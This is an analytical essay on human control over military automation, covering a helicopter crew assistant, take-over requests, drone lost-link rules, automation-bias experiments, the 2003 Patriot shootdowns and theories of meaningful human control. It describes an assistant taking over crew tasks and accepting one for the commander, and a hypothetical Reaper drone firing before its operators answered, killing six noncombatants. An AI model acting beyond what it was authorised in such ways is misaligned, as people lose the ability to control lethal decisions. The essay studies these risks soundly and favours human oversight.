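Delegation normally begins with the crew, so a crew that is too busy to delegate gets no help. Brand and Schulte (2021), in *Workload-adaptive and task-specific support for cockpit crews*, built a software assistant for military helicopters that can begin the handoff itself. It follows three rules, in order:

1. If the crew is not attending to the most important task, direct attention to it.
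2. If the crew has too much to do, simplify the task.
3. If the crew cannot do the task and failure would cost too much, take the task over.

To apply these rules, the assistant estimates how busy the crew is and why. It has a library of helicopter mission tasks and infers what each person is doing from where they look, what they press and what they say. Each task has scores for its demand on eight mental resources, such as spatial vision or speech. The assistant combines the scores of simultaneous tasks and adds a penalty where they compete for the same resource. It also runs the mission plan forward to predict when the crew will be overloaded.

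A neglected task, a predicted overload or a sudden event such as a new threat can prompt the assistant to help. It checks whether the crew is already dealing with the problem and, if not, estimates whether they could fit in the extra work. If they could, the assistant shows a message on the display. Otherwise, it offers either a button that carries out a proposed solution or a higher level of automation for that task. The assistant does the task itself only when the risk is high and the crew cannot cope, in which case it announces this aloud and adds the task to a list on the display.

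In one simulated mission, a heavily loaded helicopter was taking off as enemy troops approached. The pilot had not yet done the after-takeoff checklist, which also switches on the helicopter's electronic defences. The assistant estimated that flying the takeoff and working out the helicopter's position had already overloaded him, so it completed the checklist. He rated this 6 out of 7 for support and 5 for clarity. In another mission, the commander forgot to send an uncrewed aircraft to check the next part of the helicopter's route. Because the helicopter was about to fly there, the assistant had the planning software propose the missing task and accepted it on his behalf.

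Brand and Schulte went through 45 such interventions with the crews.

| The pilots' judgement | Share of interventions |
|---|---|
| The type of help suited the situation | 93% |
| The help was useful | 87% |
| They felt supported | 84% |
| The help came at the right time | 78% |
| They clearly understood which type of help it was | 78% |
| They had enough time to solve the problem | 67% |

The pilots thought that the assistant took away too much work in 11 percent of cases and too little in 14 percent.

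These ratings are good, but they measure the pilots' opinions. Brand and Schulte did not fly comparison missions without the assistant, so we cannot tell from the trial how many accidents it prevented. They report that the assistant saved the helicopter from total loss several times, for instance by lowering the landing gear just before touchdown, but some crews might have caught the mistake themselves. Over months of flying, crews might also come to rely on the assistant and check the landing gear less carefully, which a short trial would not reveal.

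The most worrying result is that in about 10 of the 45 cases, the pilot did not clearly understand whether the assistant was pointing out a task, making it easier or doing it for him. This is hard to avoid, because the assistant takes over when the crew has the least attention to spare for its announcements. Brand and Schulte recommend announcing the division of work in advance.

The trial used transport missions, so the assistant took over tasks such as checklists and reconnaissance orders. Its three rules don't distinguish a landing check from a decision to fire. An overloaded crew threatened by a missile launcher would meet the third rule's conditions. The designers of an assistant for attack helicopters would therefore have to list the decisions it must never take over, however busy the crew is.

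### From the automation back to the crew

Automation can signal a person to take over when it reaches its limits. Most research on these take-over requests studies self-driving cars that still need a driver in reserve. *Exploring the Temporal Design of Olfactory-Auditory Takeover Reminders in SAE Level 3* (2026) breaks the driver's response into steps: noticing the request, interpreting it, looking back at the road, choosing an action, acting, and stabilising the car. A gunner would go through much the same steps, but would look at a sensor picture from several kilometres away instead of the road.

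A person may respond quickly only because they skipped some steps. *The Design of Informative Take-Over Requests for Semi-Autonomous Cyber-Physical Systems* (Gundappa, Ellsiepen and colleagues, 2024) cites a driving experiment in which drivers reacted sooner with 5 seconds to take over than with 7, but drove worse.

#### The out-of-the-loop problem

People who have been monitoring automation are often slower or worse at taking over a task than people who have been doing it all along. Researchers call this the **out-of-the-loop problem**. *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* attributes it to loss of situation awareness and manual skill. A crew can lose awareness within minutes, while skill fades without practice.

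"Loop" here mostly means the flow of information. *Humanwashing* (2026), which criticises loose talk of humans in the loop, distinguishes this information loop from the control loop, through which a person can act on the system. A gunner who must approve every strike is in the control loop but may have been out of the information loop for several minutes.

In Endsley and Kiris's *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation* (1995), people did a navigation task using an expert system, a program that gives advice from stored rules. After the program failed, they made decisions more slowly, and this slowdown was associated with low situation awareness. How much control they had kept while the program was working made a major difference. Endsley and Kiris point to a shift from actively working with information to passively receiving it, which resembles Roth and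 Schulte's explanation of why their pilots lost track of the aircraft.

Endsley and Kaber's *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999) tested 30 people under different levels of automation. They did best when the machine carried out the actions, but recovered badly from failures if they had not been acting themselves. Their situation awareness was higher when the machine chose between the options, the opposite of what happened to Roth and Schulte's pilots. Whether automated choices help or hurt awareness may therefore depend on what people do with the attention they save.

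A 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments found the same trade-off. More automation went with better performance in normal operation and, in the nine experiments that tested it, somewhat worse performance when people had to resume the task by hand. The harm was greatest when automation moved from analysing information to choosing actions. Jamieson and Skraaning doubt whether the method can support such conclusions, because it reduced each experiment's levels of automation and its results to rankings. The basic effect is well supported, but nobody can reliably predict from a level of automation how many seconds a person will lose when resuming the task.

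*Task partitioning effects in semi-automated human–machine system performance* (2014) reports an experiment in which a computer located and identified a target, and either the pilot or the computer controlled the weapon's release. Pilots who controlled the release responded faster to a separate monitoring task than pilots under full automation. This supports leaving the final step to a person for performance as well as ethical reasons, although a quick response on a monitoring task does not show that the pilot judged the target well.

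#### What a request should contain

A request to take control that only sounds an alarm leaves the person to find the problem. Gundappa and colleagues give the example of a drone that has become unstable in strong wind at high altitude. The operator should descend, but the drone's camera shows a mountain ahead, so an operator who receives only an alarm might climb to avoid it and take the drone into worse wind.

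In an online experiment, the request took 10 seconds and the operator then had up to 7 seconds to respond. People chose the right solution more often when a voice gave the reason and the display highlighted the relevant readings. Shortening the spoken message from full sentences to fragments such as "Strong wind! High altitude!" saved about a second of speech but did not make people faster or more accurate. Highlighting each reading only as the voice mentioned it slowed them down.

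The operators in this experiment had one drone and a prepared list of likely problems. A request about a possible target would be harder to put into one sentence. A gunner who receives the message "Vehicle identified as tank, low confidence, building nearby" knows what to examine but still has to examine it.

#### When 30 seconds is not enough

Research on cars distinguishes the time a person needs to take over from the time the situation allows, called the *time budget*. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (2025), a review of this research, relates both to how well the takeover goes. When the time budget barely exceeds the time needed, a person can manage one takeover but fail when a second request arrives.

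Suppose that each request allows the gunner 30 seconds, and that understanding the situation and deciding takes 27. These are invented figures.

| Seconds after request A | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0 | Request A arrives, with a deadline at 30 seconds |
| 10 | Request B arrives, with a deadline at 40 seconds |
| 27 | The gunner answers A and turns to B, which has 13 seconds left |
| 40 | The deadline for B passes |
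| 54 | The gunner would have been ready to answer B |

The gunner misses the deadline for B by 14 seconds. The gunner could answer both properly only if B arrived at least 24 seconds after A. Turning to B at once would let A expire. Meeting both deadlines would mean giving B less than half the thought it needs.

If 27 seconds is an average, and the times follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 5 seconds, the gunner will miss the deadline for about 27 percent of requests, even when each arrives alone.

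Designers can help by having the system warn the crew earlier. In another driving study that Gundappa and colleagues cite, drivers generally preferred a system that explained the problem 30 seconds ahead and asked them to take over 15 seconds ahead. This works only if the software can predict the problem, as it might with a low battery but probably not with a missile launcher that has just switched on its radar. When it can't, the aircraft needs a safe default action in case nobody responds. With a possible target, it could keep watching without attacking.

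### When the link fails

When the link to an unmanned aircraft is lost, the crew has to hand over control without discussion, and the aircraft follows instructions chosen beforehand. The crew and anyone sharing the airspace need to know those instructions.

The Predator B's lost-link routine shows how flawed such instructions can be. If the aircraft was well below a preset height, it turned to a preset heading and climbed at full power for 51 seconds. It then flew to a point 2.5 nautical miles away along that heading and followed a loop of stored positions until the crew restored the link. It could not land by itself, so if the link never came back, it would fly until it ran out of fuel and crash somewhere along the route.

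According to the NTSB, the contractor who chose the positions used a satellite-image website where some pictures were one to three years old. Neither the contractor nor the border agency checked further that the positions were away from populated areas. On the night of the crash, the pilot who set up the mission had entered an initial lost-link height of 9,000 feet, although the aircraft was supposed to patrol at 15,000, so it could have descended out of its reserved airspace even with a working engine. The border agency had also changed some of the routes without telling air traffic control.

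Those problems arose in 2006 on an unarmed patrol over the agency's own country. The instructions for an armed aircraft also have to cover an attack that may already be under way.

| Response | What it preserves | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Return | The aircraft and what it has recorded | It may have nowhere to land, and its route may lead the enemy to the crew |
| Loiter | The chance to reconnect | It uses fuel, may stay inside the jamming, and may lose the target |
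| Abort the attack | The lives of people near a wrongly chosen target | The enemy can stop an attack with a jammer, and the aircraft still has to go somewhere |
| Continue the attack | The chance of hitting the target | Nobody can call it off |

Returning suits a Gray Eagle better than a launched effect, which might be unable to land safely. Loitering makes sense if a hill is blocking the signal and the aircraft will soon pass it, but it only delays the choice if the signal is being jammed. Aborting stops the attack but doesn't determine what happens to the aircraft, so someone must also choose a safe place for an armed weapon to come down.

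The military argument for letting a weapon continue after it loses its link is that jamming would otherwise be an easy defense against every weapon that depends on one. The argument against is that the crew can no longer pass on a warning, as in version C of the earlier example.

#### Drones that finish an attack in Ukraine

In Ukraine, jamming near the front often cuts the video link in the last part of a drone's flight, and a drone diving towards its target may also drop below the operator's radio horizon. Both Ukrainian and Russian forces have responded with *terminal guidance*. The operator finds a target on live video and marks it. Software then follows that object in the camera image and steers the drone into it, even if the link fails.

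The period without contact is usually short, though the launched effect in version C could keep searching for 14 minutes. A drone flying at 100 kilometres per hour covers the last 500 metres in 18 seconds, which is still long enough for a truck to stop beside a bus, or for the software to switch from one vehicle to a similar one as smoke drifts across the picture.

Public evidence shows that soldiers use such drones in combat. How often the drones hit the object that the operator marked is uncertain, since most success rates come from the companies that sell them or the forces that fly them. Some developers also advertise drones that can find and attack targets that no operator has selected. Reports that these drones have done so are much harder to verify, because a video of the strike looks the same whether a person or a program chose the target.

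The effect of an instruction to "continue if the link fails" therefore depends on when the link fails. If the operator has already marked a vehicle, the drone finishes an attack that a person began, but if the drone is still searching, the software has to choose the target. A crew could prevent the software from making that choice by setting the drone to continue only against an object that someone has already marked, and only for a few seconds, and otherwise to abort.

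## Whether crews check the machine's target recommendations

Requiring a gunner to approve every target protects people on the ground only if the gunner notices when the software is wrong. That depends on five conditions:

- **Independent information.** The gunner needs evidence to compare with the label, such as live video of the vehicle.
- **Time** to look at that evidence.
- **Skill**, for instance in telling a rocket launcher from a farm machine in a blurry infrared picture.
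- **Willingness to disagree** with software that has usually been right.
- **Power to stop the strike** once the gunner has decided that the software is wrong.

Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's advice instead of checking for oneself, can undermine approval even when a gunner has the evidence and the time to check. It leads to errors of commission, in which a person follows wrong advice, and errors of omission, in which a person fails to act because the machine gave no alert. Approval can prevent only errors of commission, because a missile launcher that the software has not marked never comes up for approval.

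People can also reject good advice from a machine, which psychologists call algorithm aversion. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) gives the example of the USS Vincennes, a US warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. According to the paper, the ship's combat system had identified the aircraft correctly, but the crew overrode the system under extreme stress.

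### Ten false cues

Suppose the software produces 10 false cues, about as many as in the earlier case of 200 vehicles. A reviewer who examines every cue and catches 80 percent of the false ones lets 2 through. A reviewer with the same skill who accepts half of the cues without examining them lets 6 through, made up of 5 unexamined cues and 1 of the 5 examined.

If *e* is the share of cues that the reviewer examines and *c* is the share of errors caught on examination, then

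false cues let through = 10 × (1 − *e* × *c*)

| Cues examined | Errors caught on examination | False cues let through |
|---|---|---|
| All | 80% | 2 |
| Half | 80% | 6 |
| Half | 100% | 5 |
| All | 50% | 5 |

Training the careless reviewer to perfection would only reduce the number from 6 to 5, while getting the same reviewer to examine every cue would reduce it to 2. The figures are invented, and the formula assumes that the reviewer skips cues at random. A real gunner would probably skip the cues that look most convincing, which may include the best decoys.

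### Trainee officers and labelled video

In August and September 2024, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues gave 81 Australian trainee officers the role of a gunner protecting soldiers from 500 metres away with a remotely controlled weapon. Each trainee watched 12 video clips of about 20 seconds and clicked a mouse to shoot. In some clips, a person in military or civilian clothes came out of a cabin with a rifle or a camera. In the others, a man or woman walked past with a gun or a phone. The researchers added labels that imitated the output of recognition software. A clip could have a correct label, a wrong one or none.

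The first 54 trainees saw clear footage and made the right decision 78 percent of the time. The researchers suspected that labels hardly mattered when the weapon was so easy to see, so they darkened and blurred the clips for another 27 trainees. This group made the right decision 69 percent of the time. The labels had no statistically significant effect in either round.

The trainees mostly trusted their own view of the footage, but they often misread it. The researchers' statistical model implies that when a person in military clothes held the unusually shaped camera and the label was wrong, about 68 percent of trainees would shoot in clear footage and 80 percent in blurred footage. These figures suggest that the trainees fired too readily, although Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues describe them as hesitant to fire. Correct labels brought no significant improvement, so the trainees also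 passed up help that they needed.

The experiment may have missed a real effect. The second round produced only 162 decisions for each of the two scenes. In that round, trainees who saw a wrong label reported that it had harmed their decision 45 percent of the time, compared with 34 percent in clear footage. Some trainees also found the clips too slow to create urgency, which made it easier to ignore the labels and look for themselves.

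### A robot that disagreed at random

*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) reports a very different result from a harder task. Participants saw eight images for 0.65 seconds each, every one marked with a symbol for enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to recall whether it had been marked as enemies or civilians. After they answered, a robot gave its opinion, and they could change their answer before choosing whether to fire a missile. They did not know that the robot's opinions were random.

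| Result | Laboratory, 135 people | Online, 423 people |
|---|---|---|
| Correct before the robot's opinion | 72% | 65% |
| Changed their answer when the robot disagreed | 58% | 67% |
| Correct after the robot disagreed | 54% | 41% |

The robot told participants that it could make mistakes, and the instructions included a reminder that errors could kill children. The robot's appearance made little difference to how often people changed their answers. When it was a plain machine that showed its opinion in a text box, they did so in 65 percent of disagreements.

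The evidence disappeared before the robot disagreed, so participants had to rely on memory. Those in the online experiment rated the robot's ability at 3.8 out of 5 and their own at 2.9. Deferring to a partner who seems more capable is reasonable, but nobody told participants which answers had been right, so they could not discover that the robot was guessing.

Holbrook and colleagues stress that their task does not resemble real military targeting, and they did not recruit soldiers. But an officer who receives only coordinates from a launched effect has even less to check than these participants did.

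### Cadets, the public and experience with AI

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile from the shapes of their wings and tails. Participants had 7 or 10 seconds to look at each partly hidden aircraft. They then received advice from what they believed was either an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer.

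People with the least background in AI had an estimated 20 percent chance of changing their answer after receiving AI advice. The estimate was 25 percent for people with a moderate background and 16 percent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn suggest that a little knowledge of AI makes people overconfident in it, and that they learn its limits as they gain more.

That explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is weaker than the size of the sample suggests. The percentages include changes from wrong answers to right ones, so they do not measure automation bias directly. Only 25 participants reached the top of the scale by answering both questions about AI correctly. The average participant also got just 2.65 of 5 practice rounds right, hardly better than guessing, and people who are guessing have good reason to take advice.

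In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues repeated the experiment with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people of similar age from the earlier experiment who had also attended university. When the AI gave wrong advice in the easier rounds, the cadets followed it an estimated 8 percent of the time, and the comparison group followed it 18 percent of the time.

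Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and training in AI may explain the difference, but acknowledge that they cannot prove it. Their analysis gives little support to the part about AI, because background in AI did not significantly predict who followed wrong advice once they accounted for which group people belonged to. The cadets were also better at the task, with 77 percent correct in practice compared with 52 percent for the public, but practice scores did not significantly predict who followed wrong advice either.

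The cadets may simply have been reluctant to change their minds. They rejected correct AI advice in 44 percent of all their disagreements with the AI, almost the same as the public's 45 percent. Those disagreements include cases where the AI was wrong. The published figures suggest that when the AI was right and the cadets were wrong, they rejected its advice roughly four times out of five. Someone who always rejected the software's advice would show no automation bias, but would also get no benefit from the software.

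Cadets were easier to sway on a moral question. In *Robots in the moral loop*, Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues (2025) had 62 US cadets work with a robot or human adviser for three months. The cadets then chose how to divide deaths between soldiers and civilians in an imaginary war. When the adviser recommended minimising total deaths at the civilians' expense, 20 of the 41 cadets with a robot adviser changed their answer, as did 10 of the 21 with a human adviser. Of those 30 cadets, 28 changed again after the adviser recommended the opposite.

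Because every cadet received advice, there is no way to tell whether some would have changed their answers just because the researchers asked again. But the results were similar for robot and human advisers, which suggests that either can sway people on questions with no checkable answer.

### Why the results differ

| Experiment | What people could check | Feedback on mistakes | Response to advice |
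|---|---|---|---|
| Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues | Video of the person | Some wrong labels were plain to see | No significant effect |
| Kahn and colleagues, cadets | Shape of the aircraft, seen for 7 or 10 seconds | In practice rounds only | Followed about 8% of wrong AI advice in easier rounds |
| Holbrook and colleagues | Only their memory | None | Changed their answer in 58% to 67% of disagreements |

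Ambiguity probably explains most of the difference, because people rely on advice mainly when they can't see the answer themselves. Within the experiments, too, Holbrook and colleagues' participants were more likely to defer to the advice when they had been unsure at the start, and members of the public in Horowitz and Kahn's experiment changed their answers more often in the harder rounds.

Feedback lets people learn how far to trust the software. Many of the Australian trainees said they stopped trusting the labels after seeing the first mistake. A helicopter crew may rarely get this feedback, because it may not see what a strike hit.

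In each of these experiments, about half of the advice was wrong. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review which found that people made more automation-bias errors when automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. A gunner whose software has been right for weeks may therefore check its recommendations less carefully than the participants in these experiments did.

None of the experiments tested experienced gunners, so the effect of expertise is harder to judge. Of the 81 Australian trainees, 77 had no combat experience. The experiments also cannot show how people respond when lives depend on their answers. Danger might make a gunner more careful about killing civilians, or quicker to fire at something that might kill the crew.

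### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Patriot is a US air defence system that uses radar and guided missiles to shoot down aircraft and missiles. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot crews shot down two friendly jets. The first was a British Tornado, whose two crew members died. The second was a US Navy F/A-18, shot down on 2 April as it returned to its aircraft carrier, killing the pilot, Nathan White (The Register, 2004).

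The Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait in the early hours of 23 March, local time. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710*, the Patriot battery mistook it for an Iraqi anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, and destroyed it. In a statement to Parliament, a British defence minister gave this mistake as the immediate cause and said the battery was following its self-defence rules (Caplin, 2004).

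The Patriot crew had little independent information. According to MIT Technology Review, Patriot operators see the computer's conclusions as icons on a screen. A friendly aircraft should also answer a coded radio signal, but the Tornado's equipment for doing so had failed. A press account in the AI Incident Database says a power failure had disabled the warning light, so the airmen never knew about the failure. The Tornado was about 16 miles from the battery, or one minute's flying time.

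The British inquiry listed crew training among the contributory factors, according to Aviation Safety Network's *ASN Wikibase Occurrence # 55403*. US investigators, however, found no negligence and concluded that the crew had followed procedures and fired in "perceived self-defense" (*Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004)). The crew could have held fire, but if the computer had been right that an anti-radiation missile was heading for their radar, doing so could have killed them.

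The Defense Science Board (2005), a Pentagon advisory panel, later reviewed Patriot's performance. According to SpaceNews, it concluded that the systems had too much autonomy and that operators should have played a greater role in choosing targets. It also criticised the poor identification equipment and the failure to combine data from different sensors. With these problems, even a careful operator would still have been looking at a wrong icon.

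The Army already knew that Patriot often failed to identify friendly aircraft. Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) quotes an Army briefing that cites earlier exercises, recommends manual operation and warns against "autonomous fire units". In air defence, this term usually means batteries that have lost contact with headquarters, so the warning was probably about crews who had nobody else to check with, not launchers that fired by themselves.

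### Remedies and their costs

None of these experiments compared ways of getting crews to check targets, so the evidence for remedies is mostly indirect.

Displaying the software's confidence could help a gunner decide which cues to examine. Kahn and colleagues told participants that their adviser either had been extensively tested and trained or was still in testing. Cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often after advice from the adviser described as well tested, while the description made almost no difference to the public. But both advisers were equally likely to be wrong, so the description increased cadets' trust in advice that was no better. An untested confidence score on each cue could mislead a gunner in the same way.

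Explanations can add to workload, as Vogl and colleagues found. In *Explaining Autonomous Decisions in Swarms of Human-on-the-Loop Small Unmanned Aerial Systems*, Agrawal and Cleland-Huang (2021) asked 26 students to review recordings of simulated missions in which several drones explained their actions. When several events happened at once, 83 percent of the students could not understand or check them all.

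Agrawal and Cleland-Huang then changed the display to give a full explanation only when the software had low confidence. This saves the operator's attention, but it means that operators scrutinize the software's mistakes least when it is confident. They also put the video frames the software had used to make a decision next to the explanation, so that the operator could check the evidence. This second change seems more useful for targeting.

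A forced delay makes people think before they see or accept advice. Holbrook and colleagues cite an experiment in which such measures reduced overreliance on AI when people planned healthy meals. But their own participants had to commit to an answer before seeing the robot's, and most still changed it when the robot's answer differed. A delay is unlikely to help a gunner who has nothing to examine. It also lowers fan-out, because each interaction takes longer.

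A second reviewer could catch what the first one misses. If both must approve each strike, and each independently catches 80 percent of the 10 false cues, an average of 0.4 get through. If each accepts half of the cues unexamined, 3.6 get through. If both look at the same cropped picture and make the same mistakes, the second reviewer adds nothing. Even reviewers who see separate evidence may not be independent, because both can learn the same errors from the software. *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* reports experiments in which people who had worked with a biased AI kept making its mistakes after they stopped using it.

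The second reviewer also makes the crew more likely to reject a real target. If each reviewer wrongly rejects 10 percent of real targets, the two together reject 19 percent. That error rate could be acceptable when the target is a parked truck, but not when it is a missile launcher about to fire at the helicopter.

Trainers can also plant false cues in simulator missions so that crews practice catching them. This may make crews too distrustful, since trainees in the Australian experiment who noticed one wrong label often distrusted the correct ones that followed. Crews would probably learn more from seeing where the software tends to fail, such as with camouflaged vehicles or in snow, than from random errors.

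Planted cues would at least let commanders measure how well crews check. With 10 planted cues, the careful reviewer in the earlier example would have about a 68 percent chance of catching at least 8, while the reviewer who accepts half unexamined would have about a 1 percent chance. The test would work best if crews did not know which missions contained planted cues, because a normally careless gunner may check everything when he knows he is being tested.

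## What makes human control meaningful

*Meaningful human control* is the usual term for a person having enough understanding, time and power over a use of force for the decision to be their own. A gunner who approves every target marked on the screen lacks this control, because the gunner takes part in each attack but has no influence on which vehicles the aircraft hits.

In *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, a briefing paper for diplomats at United Nations talks in Geneva, Roff and Moyes (2016) base the demand for meaningful human control on two premises. The first is that most people find it unacceptable for a machine to apply force with no human control. The second is that someone who presses a fire button because a computer indicates a target, "without cognitive clarity or awareness", does not really control the attack. A launched-effect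 mission begins with a human order, so the first premise alone rarely settles whether human control is adequate. The second means that human approval of an attack does not guarantee human control.

Moyes heads Article 36, a British campaign group that introduced the phrase "meaningful human control" in a 2013 report. Horowitz and Scharre (2015) recount in *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems* that the group set three requirements. First, the people who plan and carry out an attack need adequate information about the target area, why an object has been suggested as a target, the aims of the mission and the weapon's likely effects. Second, a human operator must start the attack by a positive action. Third, the people who assess the information and carry out the attack must be accountable for the outcome. Article 36 wanted this control over each attack, though it accepted that one attack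 could include several objects.

### What the main accounts require

Horowitz and Scharre started from weapons that soldiers already use without controversy. They reasoned that a definition which outlawed many of these would be impractical and would reveal little about what autonomy changes. Their own account has three components:

1. Operators make informed, conscious decisions about the use of weapons.
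2. They have enough information to ensure that their action is lawful, given what they know about the target, the weapon and the context.
3. Designers have built and tested the weapon, and trainers have prepared its operators, so that people can control its use effectively.

Horowitz and Scharre's example of someone without control is a person in a room who must press a button whenever a light bulb comes on. Each press fires a weapon, but the person has no idea what it will hit. They contrast this with a fighter pilot who attacks an aircraft too far away to see. The pilot also depends entirely on sensors and computers and may have only seconds to decide. They still count the pilot as in control, because the pilot uses knowledge of the weapon, the possible targets and the wider situation to judge whether firing is lawful. A quick decision can therefore pass their test if the person already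 knows enough to make that judgment.

It is hard to tell from outside whether somebody knew enough. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, suggest a way to find out, which is to ask whether the attack would have gone differently if the facts had been different. They adapt a philosophical theory of moral responsibility, on which people control an action if the process behind it responds to reasons and is their own. They then set two necessary conditions for a weapon system, which includes its human operators as well as its equipment:

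- **Tracking.** The system must demonstrably respond to the human moral reasons that are relevant in the circumstances, and to the facts that bear on them. If children were at the target, the system would register them and change its behaviour.
- **Tracing.** At least one person who designs or uses the system must be in a position to understand what it can do and what effects it may have. The same person must also be in a position to understand that others may rightly hold them responsible for those effects.

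A system can give correct answers without tracking the right thing. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe software that learned to tell wolves from huskies by detecting snow, because most of the wolf pictures showed snow. It would have classified a husky in the snow as a wolf. Target recognition software could similarly learn to recognise tanks by the churned mud around them, and a long run of correct strikes on muddy test ranges would not reveal the fault.

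Tracing can fail even when everyone means well. The programmers may know the software's limits but assume that commanders will allow for them, while the commanders accept responsibility but overestimate the software. Nobody then meets the condition, which requires the same person to understand the software's limits and accept responsibility.

On this account, human control can be meaningful even if no person decides shortly before the strike, and it does not guarantee a good decision. A commander who knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon for an unlawful attack has meaningful control over it, which is why the commander is clearly to blame.

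In their 2019 report *What Makes Human Control over Weapon Systems “Meaningful”?*, Amoroso and Tamburrini doubt that one formula can suit every weapon. They want humans to prevent malfunctions from harming civilians, keep somebody accountable, and ensure that a moral agent makes the decisions about people's lives. How much control this takes depends on what the weapon is for, where it operates and how it works. Their scale, adapted from the roboticist Noel Sharkey, starts with the most human control, unlike NATO's.

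| Sharkey's level | Who selects the target and starts the attack |
|---|---|
| 1 | A person does both |
| 2 | A program suggests several targets and a person chooses |
| 3 | A program selects a target and a person must approve the attack |
| 4 | A program does both, while a person supervises and can stop it |
| 5 | A program does both, within limits that people set beforehand |

Amoroso and Tamburrini would require level 1 or 2 by default, and allow less control only where states had agreed on an exception. Level 3 could be enough for a target that people had chosen during planning, or in a desert or on the high seas once a person had confirmed that no civilians were there. Level 4 could be enough for purely defensive systems that shoot down incoming rockets and shells. They treat loitering, swarming and machine learning as reasons for more control, because each makes a weapon harder to predict.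 They reject level 5 unless the time and area are so limited that the operator still, in effect, chooses the target.

Amoroso and Tamburrini count a salvo fired at a particular column of tanks as level 1, even if the missiles divide the tanks among themselves, because a person has chosen the targets. Brimstone, a British missile, can instead search a "kill box" that the operator has drawn on the map. Amoroso and Tamburrini call this a borderline case but conclude that the missile makes the targeting decision, even though the operator must believe that valid targets are inside the box.

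### Control before the launch

All of these accounts allow for decisions people make long before an attack. Lena Trabucco, a scholar of international law, focuses on those decisions in Just Security's *Embedded Human Judgment in the Age of Autonomous Weapons*. Designers choose the training data and decide what the operator will see. Commanders decide whether to use a weapon at all, and can limit it to one area, one kind of target or a fixed period. Operators then guide the weapon, watch it and stop it if necessary, but Trabucco thinks that in some ways they have the least control of anyone involved.

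In a launched-effect crew, other people make important decisions before the gunner sees a marked vehicle. They have set the threshold for marking it and chosen the images used to train the software, and a commander has picked the road. If the training images were badly chosen, a gunner with five seconds to act cannot correct the problem.

In an earlier article for the Modern War Institute at West Point, Trabucco imagines a Reaper drone that detects enemy forces in a vehicle and predicts that they will reach a residential area in 15 seconds. It requests authorisation to strike. Its operators are still deliberating when the drone fires with one second left, killing six noncombatants. Trabucco argues that asking only whether the operator had control would overlook the designers and the planner who authorised the drone to strike in remote areas. She is surely right about this case, because nothing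 the operator knew or thought could have mattered once the drone could fire without an answer.

*Context Appropriate Human Involvement Across the AI System Lifecycle*, a 2024 paper by Boardman and McNeish from the British government's defence laboratory, lists conditions in which nobody can supervise a weapon live: the enemy may jam the link, the attack may be too fast, or there may be too many systems to follow. People can then control the weapon only by setting limits in advance on time, place and behaviour, and rules for when it must abort.

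Roff has also moved the emphasis towards rules. In *Magnifying human confusion*, a 2024 essay for the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law, she writes that meaningful human control, a concept she helped develop, was always about processes and rules, never about physical control of a weapon.

The main objection to the life-cycle view is that a commander who sets limits in advance cannot know who will be there when the weapon strikes. Amoroso and Tamburrini make this point against a Dutch proposal that commanders exercise control while planning an attack. They accept that this may work for a target at a known position, such as a bridge, but it helps little with targets that appear during the mission, especially if the weapon loiters while conditions change. Roff and Moyes likewise insisted in their 2016 paper that somebody must make a legal judgement about each attack at the tactical level,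 and that orders from higher command cannot replace that judgement. Roff's later emphasis on rules is compatible with this because a rule can require a new human judgement for every attack.

The table shows how the delay between the last human decision and the strike affects the chance that at least one civilian vehicle enters the attack area in that time. It assumes that vehicles enter at random, at an average rate of either one or 60 an hour. The chance is 1 − e^(−*rt*), where *r* is the average rate and *t* is the delay.

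| Time since the last human decision | Quiet road, 1 vehicle an hour | Busy road, 60 vehicles an hour |
|---|---|---|
| 18 seconds | 0.5% | 26% |
| 2 minutes | 3% | 86% |
| 20 minutes | 28% | Almost 100% |

The software may correctly ignore a vehicle that enters the area, but after the decision, only the software can protect the people in the vehicle. A Ukrainian drone with terminal guidance may fly without contact for about 18 seconds, while the authorisation in version C lasts 20 minutes. Limits that a commander sets beforehand can provide most of the protection on an empty road, but on a busy one they leave far more to the software.

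### Versions A, B and C

In version A, the gunner watches the video, picks a vehicle and orders the strike. In version B, software marks a vehicle and the gunner has seconds to approve. In version C, the crew authorises attacks on one type of vehicle in a set area for 20 minutes, and the link may fail.

| Account | Version A | Version B | Version C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roff and Moyes | Control | Control only if the gunner understands what the strike will do | Doubtful, and worse once the link fails |
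| Horowitz and Scharre | Control | Depends on what the gunner already knows | Possible if the crew knows enough about the area and the weapon |
| Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven | Control | Depends on whether the gunner would reject a wrong mark | No control on an open road with the robots of 2018, but possible in principle |
| Amoroso and Tamburrini | Control (level 1) | Too little control on this road (level 3) | Too little control (level 4, then level 5) |
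| Trabucco | Control shared with designers and commanders | Shared, but the gunner's part may be small | Possible if designers and commanders have done their parts well |

The case is invented, and the people who proposed these accounts might qualify some of the verdicts. The verdicts on version A assume that the video is clear and the gunner knows the weapon. Even then, a gunner who has control can be wrong. The Australian trainee officers who mistook a camera for a rifle used their own judgement, and on most of these accounts they controlled their shots.

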